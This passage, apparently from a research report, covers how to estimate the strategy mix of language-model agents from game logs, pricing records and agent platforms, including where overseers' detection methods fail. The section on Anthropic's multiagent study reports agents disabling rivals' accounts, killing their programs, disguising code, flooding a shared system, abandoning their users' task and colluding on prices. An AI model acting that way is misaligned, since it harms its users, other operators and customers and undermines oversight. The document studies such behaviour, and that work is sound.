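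Harmful influence may spread too. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had three agents talk and play five rounds of a social dilemma. Before and after each game, an agent with a standard "competitive game player" prompt answered yes-or-no questions about its traits. Its two partners either had the same prompt or were one benevolent and one malicious player. The table shows how much the agent's Machiavellianism score, which ranges from 0 to 100, changed.

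| Model | Partners with the same prompt | One benevolent and one malicious partner |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +6 | +36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +14 | +25 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −9 | −8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | +1 |

Two models' questionnaire answers changed considerably more when they played with a malicious player, while the other two models' answers hardly differed between conditions. Repeating the system prompt during play increased the change for several models. These results don't show that any model's strategy changed, because a model that gives Machiavellian answers may still play tit-for-tat.

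When an agent's behavior changes during an interaction, its partners may not be the cause. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* (Zheng, Luo and Luu, 2026) gave copies of Qwen3-122B private briefs about a budget decision and then an unrelated personality questionnaire. In one of two scenarios, the copies' five personality scores changed by a total of 1.68 points after 30 rounds of discussion, compared with 0.76 without discussion. But copies that wrote to themselves for 30 rounds changed by 1.45 points. The difference between discussion and writing alone wasn't statistically significant in either scenario. Most of the drift may therefore come from the text that accumulates in an agent's memory, as seems to have happened when Llama 2 drifted back to cooperating with a defector.

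The share of agents needed to change a population's behavior can vary widely. In *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents try to choose the same word, and a committed minority always uses a different word from the established one. In populations running a small DeepSeek model, a minority of 3% could replace one established word with another, while the reverse change needed more than 63%. A minority too small to make a change directly can sometimes succeed by first moving the population to a third word, but fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word required less total commitment than the direct route.

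The naming game has no temptation to defect, so these thresholds don't apply to the prisoner's dilemma. If something similar happens there, an overseer could easily miss the minority responsible, because SFEM may fail to detect strategies with a share below about 5%.

### Estimating a mix that is changing

If ALLD agents make up 10% of a platform's agents in January and 30% in February, an estimate from the combined log will be about 20%, even though the share may have been near 20% on hardly any day. We should state the period that each estimated share covers.

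The simplest remedy is to cut the log into time windows and run SFEM on each. Shorter windows follow changes more closely but contain fewer informative rounds per agent. The analysis of each window must also use the earlier rounds as history. If a window begins in round 7 of the TFT example above and the software treats that round as the opening move, the TFT agent appears to have opened with a defection, so ALLD fits better. With the earlier rounds included, TFT and ALLD fit the last four moves equally well.

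Windows can't always show what kind of change took place. ALLD's share may rise because existing agents switched to it or because new agents that use it arrived. It may also stay at 20% while some agents adopt ALLD and just as many abandon it. We have to follow individual agents to tell these cases apart.

A hidden Markov model does this by treating the strategy as a hidden state that may change from one round to the next. Besides the shares at the start, it has a probability of switching from each strategy to every other. For each agent, the calculation repeats two steps in every round:

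1. Adjust the probabilities of the strategies for the chance that the agent has just switched.
2. Apply Bayes' rule to the agent's next move.

Suppose the only strategies are TFT and ALLD, and each is equally likely at first. The tremble rate is 10%, and an agent has a 5% chance of switching strategies before each round. The agent cooperates for 20 rounds with a partner that always cooperates. If we assumed a fixed strategy, it would then take 20 defections to bring the odds back to even. In the hidden Markov model, the probability of ALLD levels off at about 0.7% during the cooperative rounds, because the agent might have just switched. It then rises to 35% after one defection, 84% after two and 97% after three.

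The software estimates the switching probabilities together with the other parameters, using a version of the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Allowing switches creates a new ambiguity, because a switch and a tremble can explain the same moves. If the list also includes GRIM, this record could also come from a GRIM agent that defected by mistake and then kept defecting. With the rates above, one tremble by a GRIM agent is about twice as likely as one switch to ALLD.

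A log of a single supergame, however long, may never be enough to tell whether an agent is still playing GRIM or has switched to ALLD, but new supergames help. A GRIM agent starts each one by cooperating unless it trembles again, while an agent that has switched to ALLD starts by defecting. After two supergames that open with defections, a switch is about 38 times as likely as repeated trembles.

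### Similar totals from different individuals

In the network study by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues, the language-model agents had an overall cooperation rate similar to people's but varied less than people did. The researchers compared the human players with both the agents and a hypothetical population whose members all decide by tossing the same biased coin. For each population, they measured how far individual cooperation rates would have to move, on average, to match the human distribution. When neighbours on the grid changed every round, the coin-tossers were closer to the human distribution, at a distance of 0.125 compared with 0.136 for the agents. The coin-tossers were also closer on a fixed network where some players had many more neighbours than others, at 0.074 compared with 0.091. The agents were closer when neighbours changed every round on the uneven network.

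When AI agents on the fixed grid had just defected, the link between their neighbours' cooperation and their own next move was the reverse of that seen in humans. Replacing a fifth of the agents with random players brought some results closer to the human ones, but the responses to neighbours still didn't match.

### How much evidence 200 agents provide

Agents may act alike because they influence one another or because they have the same base model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) calls the second case monoculture and warns that it can produce correlated strategies. An overseer could keep the agents apart during a test, which would remove the influence but not the monoculture.

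We can estimate how much evidence is lost with a formula from survey statistics. Suppose a sample of N agents contains m agents on each base model, and the correlation between two agents on the same model is ρ. The effective sample size, the number of independent agents that would estimate a share equally precisely, is

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

If 200 agents run on four base models, 50 on each, and ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is 200/(1 + 49 × 0.5), or about 8.

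Correlation between agents matters most for strategies that we haven't seen. If a share p of all agents plays ALLD (always defect), the chance that n independent agents include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound with 95% confidence. The bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/200), or 1.5%, for 200 independent agents and 31% for 8. Finding no ALLD among 200 agents is therefore reassuring if they are independent, but nearly useless if they are so correlated that they count as only 8.

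The 31% is approximate because the formula matches the precision of an estimated share, not the chance of seeing no defectors, which also depends on how defectors are spread across base models. If each base model has either no ALLD agents or one fixed, sizeable share of them, the bound is about 36%. If the shares follow a beta distribution, a common choice for modelling proportions, the bound is about 16%. Both are at least ten times the bound for independent agents.

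The calculation also assumes that we want to generalize to agents on other base models. If every agent on the platform runs on one of these four models, and we sample 200 of them at random, the 1.5% bound is correct for the platform as it is now. The correlation matters again when a fifth model is added, or when a developer updates one of the four, because a quarter of the agents may then change together.

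### Measured correlations

The 0.5 is an assumption, and the available measurements cover answers to questions rather than strategies. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) recorded which factual questions small language models got wrong. For two agents on the same model, the average correlation between errors was 0.68, which made ten agents equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. The correlation ranged from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. One cause seems to be preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model more likely to give the preferred of two answers. In the model Tulu 3, it raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80.

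The correlation also depends on the task and on whether the agents communicate. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) converted agreement between copies of Qwen2.5-7B to the same scale. Before the copies saw each other's answers, the correlation was 0.97 for hard multiple-choice questions and 0.51 for mathematical problems. After a debate, the correlation for mathematical problems rose to 0.78. Zheng and colleagues found much lower correlations, from −0.08 to 0.13, in how much the personality scores of agents in the same discussion changed.

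The table applies some of these values to the 200 agents, with effective sample sizes rounded to whole agents.

| Correlation within a base model | Effective sample | Upper bound on ALLD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent agents) | 200 | 1.5% |
| 0.13 (highest value in Zheng and colleagues) | 27 | 11% |
| 0.5 (assumed) | 8 | 31% |
| 0.68 (average in Begin and colleagues) | 6 | 39% |
| 0.97 (multiple choice, Bertalanič and Fortuna) | 4 | 53% |

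Agents on different models aren't necessarily independent either. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.40 between different models' errors, partly because some questions are hard for all of them. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.52 between five different models that classified software. If agents' strategies were as strongly correlated as the errors in Begin and colleagues' study, both within and between models, our 200 agents would be equivalent to only about two independent ones. This estimate may well be too pessimistic, because training pushes every model towards the right answer to a factual question, and a prisoner's dilemma has no right answer.

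Different prompts should also make agents less alike. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44. The correlation was −0.33 between copies told to be honest and copies told to bet against the truth. Independently built agents have different prompts, so they could be less correlated than identical copies. But a strong default may persist even when the prompt changes. In Huynh and colleagues' games, 99.7% of Gemini players given the original prompt contributed exactly 2 units in every round, and rewording the prompt hardly changed the average contribution.

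An overseer could measure the correlation for strategies directly by comparing ALLD's share across base models. If ALLD makes up 10% of agents overall, a correlation of 0.5 means its share varies between base models with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. Four models are too few to estimate that spread well, and adding agents on the same four barely helps. With 400 agents and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample is still about 8. With 200 agents spread evenly over 20 base models, the effective sample would be about 36, and the bound would fall to 8%.

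## What carries over from experimental games to deployed agents

Most of the estimates described so far come from games in which researchers decided which action counted as cooperation, set the payoffs, chose who met whom and recorded every move. An overseer who wants to know the strategy mix of agents that buy, sell and negotiate for their operators lacks much of this control and information.

### What a game supplies

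The table lists six things that an experiment supplies and a deployment may not.

| An experiment supplies | Without it |
|---|---|
| Actions labelled C or D | SFEM, behavioural profiles and classifiers have nothing to work on |
| Known payoffs | We can't tell whether the agents face a prisoner's dilemma, how well each strategy does against the mix, or which human results make a fair comparison |
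| Identified partners | We can't reconstruct the history that a reciprocator responds to |
| Repeated meetings | We see only opening moves, which can't show how to divide the cooperative agents among ALLC, TFT, GRIM and WSLS |
| Complete logs | Retaliation looks unprovoked if the log omits the defection that caused it, so a TFT or GRIM agent may pass for ALLD |
| One account per agent | We estimate shares of accounts, some of which may belong to people or to copies of one agent, and the standard errors are too small |

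Payoff data matters least for estimating strategy shares. SFEM can estimate the shares of ALLD, TFT and GRIM without it, because these strategies respond only to actions.

A labelling error can affect more than one round, because we use each move both as a choice to explain and as part of the history that later choices respond to. Suppose a TFT agent never trembles, but we mislabel 10% of all moves at random. A round appears to fit TFT if we label both the agent's move and its partner's previous move correctly, or get both wrong. This happens with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the agent appears to tremble in 18% of rounds. GRIM is even more sensitive to labelling errors. If we mislabel one early cooperation as a defection, GRIM prescribes defection for the rest of the supergame, and every later cooperative move counts as a deviation from GRIM.

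Losing track of partners can be worse. Suppose a TFT agent deals alternately with partner A, which always cooperates, and partner B, which always defects. If our log doesn't distinguish A from B, the agent seems to face one partner that alternates between cooperating and defecting.

| | Eight rounds |
|---|---|
| Partners' moves (A, B, A, B and so on) | C D C D C D C D |
| The agent's moves | C C C D C D C D |
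| What TFT prescribes against a single partner | C C D C D C D C |

The agent follows TFT perfectly with each partner, but its moves match TFT in only two of the eight rounds. They match ALLC in five rounds and GRIM in five.

Whether to count accounts or agents depends partly on the question. If one operator runs 50 copies of an ALLD agent on a platform with 200 accounts, a newcomer has a 25% chance of meeting ALLD in its first encounter. But those 50 accounts reflect one operator's decision and could all disappear at once.

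### Pricing software on Amazon

Competing firms have used pricing software in real markets for more than a decade, and each firm's earnings depend on the others' prices. Keeping prices high corresponds to cooperation between the firms and undercutting corresponds to defection, although customers pay more when the firms cooperate.

Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2016), in *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace*, tried to find the sellers that used pricing software. Amazon's data service returned prices without the sellers' identities, so they collected the public offer pages instead. They recorded competing sellers' prices for 1,641 best-selling products every 25 minutes over about four months in 2014 and 2015.

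For each seller and product, they compared the seller's price over time with three possible targets: the lowest price among the other sellers, the second-lowest price, and Amazon's own price. They counted a seller as algorithmic if its price changed at least 20 times and had a rank correlation of at least 0.7 with one of the targets. By this test, 543 sellers (2.4% of those in the data) were algorithmic. Requiring only ten changes would have raised the number to 918.

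Chen and colleagues had no list of sellers known to use pricing software, so they couldn't measure the test's error rate. Two sellers might also move their prices together because they share a supplier, though that explanation is less likely when prices change 20 times within a few weeks.

The test identifies which prices a seller follows, which is only part of a strategy. It uses rank correlation, which ignores the size of the gap between two prices. A seller that always undercuts the cheapest rival by a cent and one that always charges 20% more than that rival both have a correlation of 1, although only the first is trying to take the rival's customers. The targets are also hard to tell apart. Of 543 sellers, the test matched 426 to the lowest price, 425 to the second-lowest and 176 to Amazon's, so many sellers matched more than one target.

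Even the payoffs are uncertain in this market, because undercutting a rival by a cent doesn't guarantee the sale. About 82% of Amazon's sales go through the Buy Box, the default purchase button on a product's page, which Amazon assigns to one seller at a time. A prediction that the cheapest seller would win the Buy Box was right only 50–60% of the time. A model that also used customer feedback and other features was right 75–85% of the time for products with many sellers.

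Many sellers rent their software from repricing companies, and the software's menus limit which strategies a seller can use. A seller typically chooses how far to undercut the cheapest rival, sets a minimum price, and decides what the software should do on reaching it. An undercutting rule keeps the price at the minimum, while a resetting rule raises it to a preset maximum and starts cutting again. An analyst who has seen the menus therefore has a much better list of candidate strategies than one who starts from the prices alone.

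One repricing company's records from 2018 to 2020 contain about 1.3 billion price notifications and show which rule each of its clients' offers followed. We can count the strategies behind these offers directly, as with Axelrod's programs, but we have to infer the rules behind other sellers' offers from their prices. Resetting produces a sawtooth pattern of repeated small cuts followed by a large rise. A cautious definition might require at least seven cuts in a row and at least four such cycles. This avoids many false alarms but misses some real resetters, for example when a delayed update merges two cuts into one.

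The records also show that competitors follow a price rise, but only partly. The company's system was sometimes too busy to carry out every scheduled reset. Which resets failed depended mainly on how busy it was with unrelated products, so the failures worked much like a randomised experiment. On days when a scheduled reset took place, the seller's own price averaged about 7.7% higher than on days when it failed, and its competitors' prices averaged about 1.2% higher.

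The mix of these two rules can greatly affect the prices customers pay. Two undercutters drive each other down to their minimum prices. When a resetter paired with an undercutter jumps to a higher price, the undercutter follows to just below it. In theory, prices in such a mixed pair can average close to what a monopolist would charge, while two sellers with the same rule compete the price down to cost. If sellers meet in random pairs and a share u of them undercuts while the rest reset, the proportion of mixed pairs is 2u(1 − u), which is 18% when nine in ten sellers undercut and 50% when half do.

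Counting price cuts would hardly distinguish a resetter from an undercutter. By the definition above, a resetter makes at least seven cuts for every rise, so at least 87.5% of its price changes look like an undercutter's. The rises set it apart, but an analyst who samples prices too rarely may miss them.

### Pricing software at German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, which have to report every price change to a government unit in real time. The price records are therefore unusually complete, and researchers can use wholesale prices to estimate margins. But the records don't show which stations use pricing software.

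The researchers inferred this from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), describe the test in an article also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. For each station, the team measured how many times a day its price changed, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and local weather. They then found the week in which each measure changed most sharply. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test.

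Some stations will meet the criterion of two breaks within four weeks by coincidence. If every station had exactly one break in each measure, in independent random weeks over a three-year period, about 27% would meet it. The real rate is presumably lower, because some stations may have no clear break in some of the measures. The timing is also reassuring, because most of the breaks happened in the summer of 2017, when, judging by suppliers' promotional material, the software seems to have become widely available.

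Comparing adopters' margins with other stations' could be misleading, because a station with a better manager might both adopt sooner and earn more. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would adopt, since a brand's headquarters may subsidise the software for all its stations, regardless of their individual circumstances. They estimated that adoption raised margins by roughly 15%. Only stations with local competitors gained. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted. When all did, margins were almost 40% higher than in markets where none did.

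Several strategy mixes could have produced these estimates of adoption and outcomes. The study's most direct evidence about strategy is how stations respond to a rival's price change. In markets where every station had adopted, stations became more likely to respond to a price cut with an immediate cut of their own, but no more likely to respond to a price rise. This could be retaliation that keeps prices high, as in TFT or GRIM, but a seller competing for customers also matches price cuts.

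An earlier draft (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives two further reasons to suspect retaliation. In two-station markets, margins began to rise only about a year after both stations had adopted pricing algorithms. The more expensive station also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one. The researchers think the algorithms learned that undercutting is unprofitable when the rival immediately cuts its price too.

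This is plausible, but it doesn't show what would happen after a price cut that no station had a commercial reason to make. Tran and Yu could force such a cut on a simulated seller and see whether its partner reacted. The German data include only cuts that stations chose to make, and a station may cut its price because it expects its rival to do the same.

They also couldn't observe which software each station used. If two stations rent the same program, it might coordinate their prices using data from both, without either station having to retaliate. Clark and Ershov point out that regulators would have to treat that case differently from one in which separate programs learn to keep prices high.

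### A tournament of submitted prompts

Softmax's *Ledger*, an online tournament running in September 2026, resembles Axelrod's tournaments, except that entrants can submit a prompt instead of a program. Eight agents play 14 rounds under fixed public names, and every pair meets twice. On average, half of the meetings are prisoner's dilemmas. The rest are either trust games, in which one player invests and the other decides how much to return, or ultimatum games, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject it. In all three, fair play pays 6 coins, exploiting a partner pays 10 to 12, and being exploited pays nothing.

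Ledger provides most of what deployments lack, including labelled actions, fixed names and a full public record. The trust and ultimatum games also reveal part of each agent's rule directly. In the ultimatum game, the responder must state its minimum acceptable amount before seeing the offer, so we know how it would have answered every possible offer.

The standard strategies don't fit Ledger well. TFT and GRIM, as researchers usually define them, look only at the current pair's history, but two agents in Ledger meet only twice, and both meetings are prisoner's dilemmas only a quarter of the time. On average, an agent plays two dilemmas with fewer than two of its seven partners, so we rarely see how it responds in a dilemma to a partner that defected against it earlier. An agent can also respond to what its partner did to others, because it sees the partner's whole public record and a board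 of reviews. A candidate list for Ledger would therefore need rules such as "cooperate if the partner cooperated in its most recent dilemma, whoever it was playing".

The scoring also changes the incentives, because an agent's score is the median of its payoffs. Softmax chose the median so that two colluding agents couldn't inflate their scores by paying each other large sums. If an agent earns 6 coins in eight of its 14 meetings, its score is 6 even if it exploits its partners in all six of the others, or they all exploit it. The coins form a prisoner's dilemma in each meeting, but a single defection often doesn't change the score. An agent that forgives a defection may therefore be generous, or it may have worked out that the defection didn't affect its score.

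Every submitted prompt runs on Claude, so the entrants are less independent than they look, and the small field makes this worse. On 21 September 2026 the ranking listed seven entries, all with the same rating and two with nearly identical names. An analyst could use Softmax's two scripted players, a forgiving reciprocator and a greedy one, to check whether a method recovers known strategies.

Because Softmax's server runs the prompts, the organisers could also give a copy of any entrant an invented record and see how it responds, just as we could test a submitted program. They would have to repeat each test, since a language model may give different answers to the same record.

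### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote, has far more participants than any tournament. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from more than 120,000 accounts between late January and early March 2026. One of their measures is called reciprocity and, from its name, seems to be what we need to infer the agents' strategy mix.

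Reciprocity here means that two agents each commented on the other's contributions at least once. There were about 1.15 million directed links between agents, and 18,855 pairs had links in both directions, a reciprocity rate of 3.3%. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite rates of 22% to 60% for human platforms.

Unlike reciprocity in a repeated game, the Moltbook measure ignores the order of the comments and whether one was a reaction to the other. Two agents that comment on whatever appears at the top of the feed would count as reciprocal if each happened to find the other's posts there. The rate may also be too low, because the platform's interface didn't return deep comment threads completely. The researchers collected some popular threads again in full, but in the other threads, a pair would look one-sided if the author's reply was in a part they missed.

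On Moltbook, neither commenting nor staying silent corresponds to cooperation or defection. A cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma gives up something to benefit its partner. An agent that comments on Moltbook gives up almost nothing, and it's unclear whether the recipient benefits, particularly since 64.6% of the comments had no argumentative connection to the post they answered. Upvoting is slightly closer to cooperation, because it adds to another agent's reputation score. But 97.3% of comments received no upvotes, and the platform offers agents no reward that would give the score a known value.

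The silence may also result from the instructions the agents follow. Many of them run on OpenClaw, an open-source framework that can fetch a checklist from Moltbook every 30 minutes and carry it out. The checklist included commenting but did not at first include upvoting. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, agents ignored general encouragement such as "upvote good posts" until the platform made upvoting an explicit step. A redesign of the checklist in March halved the number of posts per day.

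Strategies fitted to this log would reflect the platform's checklist as much as the agents' own rules. Any change to the checklist could look like thousands of agents independently changing strategy at once. Few agents stay long enough for a repeated game. Of those with at least five posts or comments, 92.7% had become inactive at least two days before the study ended.

It's also unclear what kind of program runs each account. The busiest persistent account made 58,995 posts and comments, with a median of 0.012 seconds between them. It was probably run by a script sending prepared messages in batches, rather than an agent that reads each post and decides how to respond.

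Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, studied behaviour more obviously connected to cooperation, because warning others about dangerous advice could benefit the whole group. They searched 39,026 posts for words that prompt action, such as "run", "use" and "should", and found them in 18.4%. They then sorted 5,712 comments by keyword into endorsements, warnings, insults and everything else. Warnings made up a higher proportion of comments on posts with action words than on other posts.

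Even so, we can't treat a warning as a contribution to a public good. We don't know what the agent gave up to write it, or whether it protected anyone, since Manik and Wang had no data on whether other agents carried out the instructions. The keywords also allow another explanation, because a harmless post that contains "use" counts as an instruction, and replies to posts about running software may contain words like "unsafe" simply because of the subject. The study shows that some agents write warnings, but not whether the same agents would give something up to help others.

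### Conflicts without a payoff matrix

In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents' actions clearly affected one another. Three copies of the same Claude model were each told to translate the same program into a different language. All three had access to the machine running the program, and none knew at first that the others existed. Only one translation could be in use at a time. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

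The agents often assumed that the others were sabotaging them and retaliated. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down the others' programs, and disguised their own code. Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes. An episode ended by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one agent refused to continue, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. The rest remained unsettled. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most of those with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

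In a prisoner's dilemma, the researcher sets the payoffs, which determine whether a move counts as cooperation or defection. Without set payoffs, we can't confirm that a truce is cooperation or that force is defection. In some Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers gave up the task their user had set. From the losing users' point of view, their agents failed. Whether giving up was cooperative depends on how we weigh each user's wishes against the damage of a longer conflict, which the instructions didn't specify.

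The outcomes also describe groups rather than individual agents. If 20% of agents would use force and each group contained three independent agents, 49% of groups would include at least one forceful agent. Someone who read the share of forceful outcomes as the share of forceful agents would overestimate it by a factor of more than two. (Three copies of one model aren't independent, so we can't simply reverse the calculation for Anthropic's results.)

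The final outcome can hide the responses that would identify a strategy. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the related Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic counts these episodes as truces. To estimate strategies, we'd need the sequence of moves: who interfered first, how the others responded, and whether those responses stopped once the interference did.

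Another of Anthropic's tasks fits a game more closely. Agents had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They soon flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests but accepted only 117 jobs. We could define cooperation as keeping one's requests below a set rate, and use the number of accepted jobs as the payoff. This game would be close to the common pool game that Willis, Zhao and their colleagues used.

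Anthropic also ran two economic games. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time, which hurt their earnings. In a pricing game, three to eight sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public list. All the agents in these experiments were Claude models, and Anthropic expects deployed agents to vary more because they will have different backgrounds and instructions.

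### Testing whether a strategy carries over

None of these studies estimates a strategy mix in a game and then tests the prediction on the same agents in a richer or live setting. Anthropic used both games and richer tasks, but didn't compare how each model behaved in the two. Some proposals for regulation depend on whether behavior carries over. For example, Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities could run pricing algorithms through simulated scenarios before firms use them, and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high. This would protect customers only if the algorithms behaved the same way in the market as in the simulation.

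A direct test would begin with agents from many operators, built on as many base models as possible. Researchers would keep each agent's model version, prompt, tools and memory settings fixed. The agents would play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against scripted partners that create informative rounds. From their moves, the researchers would estimate each agent's strategy and the overall mix. They would publish their predictions before the second stage.

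In that stage, the same agents might exchange real work. For example, one could clean a dataset while the other checks a program, and each could do the job properly or save money by skimping. The researchers would decide beforehand how many hidden checks a job must fail to count as skimping. They would also measure what proper work costs the agent and what it is worth to the partner, to confirm that the exchange is a prisoner's dilemma.

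If most agents worked properly, the records would again contain few informative rounds. The researchers could spoil a few deliveries at random before they reach the partner, much as the computer reversed some actions in the experiments of Fudenberg and colleagues. If an agent's partner otherwise always works properly, the agent's behavior would then differ depending on its strategy.

| Strategy estimated in the game | Predicted work after one spoiled delivery |
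|---|---|
| ALLC | Always proper |
| TFT | Poor once, then proper again |
| GRIM | Poor for the rest of the relationship |
| ALLD | Poor throughout, including before the spoiled delivery |

Even if the strategy estimates predict an agent's work correctly, a simpler method might do just as well. The researchers should compare the estimates with at least three alternatives: predicting the same average behaviour for every agent, predicting each agent's behaviour from its base model, and predicting it from the goal in its prompt. The games add little if one sentence about maximising points, like the one Pal and colleagues used, predicts an agent's work as well as a long series of games does.

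We also need to know how consistent the agents are within each setting. Suppose we measure how readily each agent retaliates twice in each setting, and the two measurements correlate at 0.8 in the game and 0.5 in the exchange of work. Even if the underlying tendency were identical in both settings, we would expect a measurement from the game to correlate with one from the exchange at only √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. Without repeated measurements, we might mistake inconsistency within a setting for a failure of the tendency to carry over.

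The number of agents has to be fairly large. Suppose that 70% of the agents classified as reciprocators retaliate after a spoiled delivery, compared with 50% of those classified as ALLC. We'd need about 90 independent agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Agents that share a base model provide less evidence than the same number of independent agents. Comparing agents that have the same base model but different prompts partly addresses this, since a tendency common to the whole model can't then explain the difference.

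We can also test a prediction based on the mix as a whole. When new defectors joined the three imaginary populations at the start, cooperation fell to 32% in the one with TFT and to 40% in the other two. Researchers could add scripted agents that always skimp until they make up a fifth of the participants, and see which figure is closer to the cooperation rate they observe. They would have to recalculate both figures for the actual length of the relationships and the observed rate of mistakes.

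If the predictions fail, the agents may follow different rules in the two settings, or the researchers may have drawn the line between proper and poor work in the wrong place. The best way to find out why is to move from the game to the richer setting in small steps. One version could keep the game's payoffs but describe the actions as work. Another could let the agents choose how much effort to put in, and a third could leave them to work out the payoffs for themselves. If the predictions hold until the agents have to estimate the payoffs, their estimates are the likely problem. Half of the agents should go through the steps in reverse, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of practice for an effect of the setting.

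Researchers would have less control on a live platform. They could ask operators for permission to spoil a few low-value deliveries and compensate them for the losses, or they could use accidental failures, such as the resets that Amazon sellers' software didn't carry out. Operators would also keep changing prompts and models during the test. Researchers would need a record of those changes and should retest a sample of the updated agents in the original game. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether an agent behaved differently on the platform because its strategy didn't carry over or because its operator had changed it.
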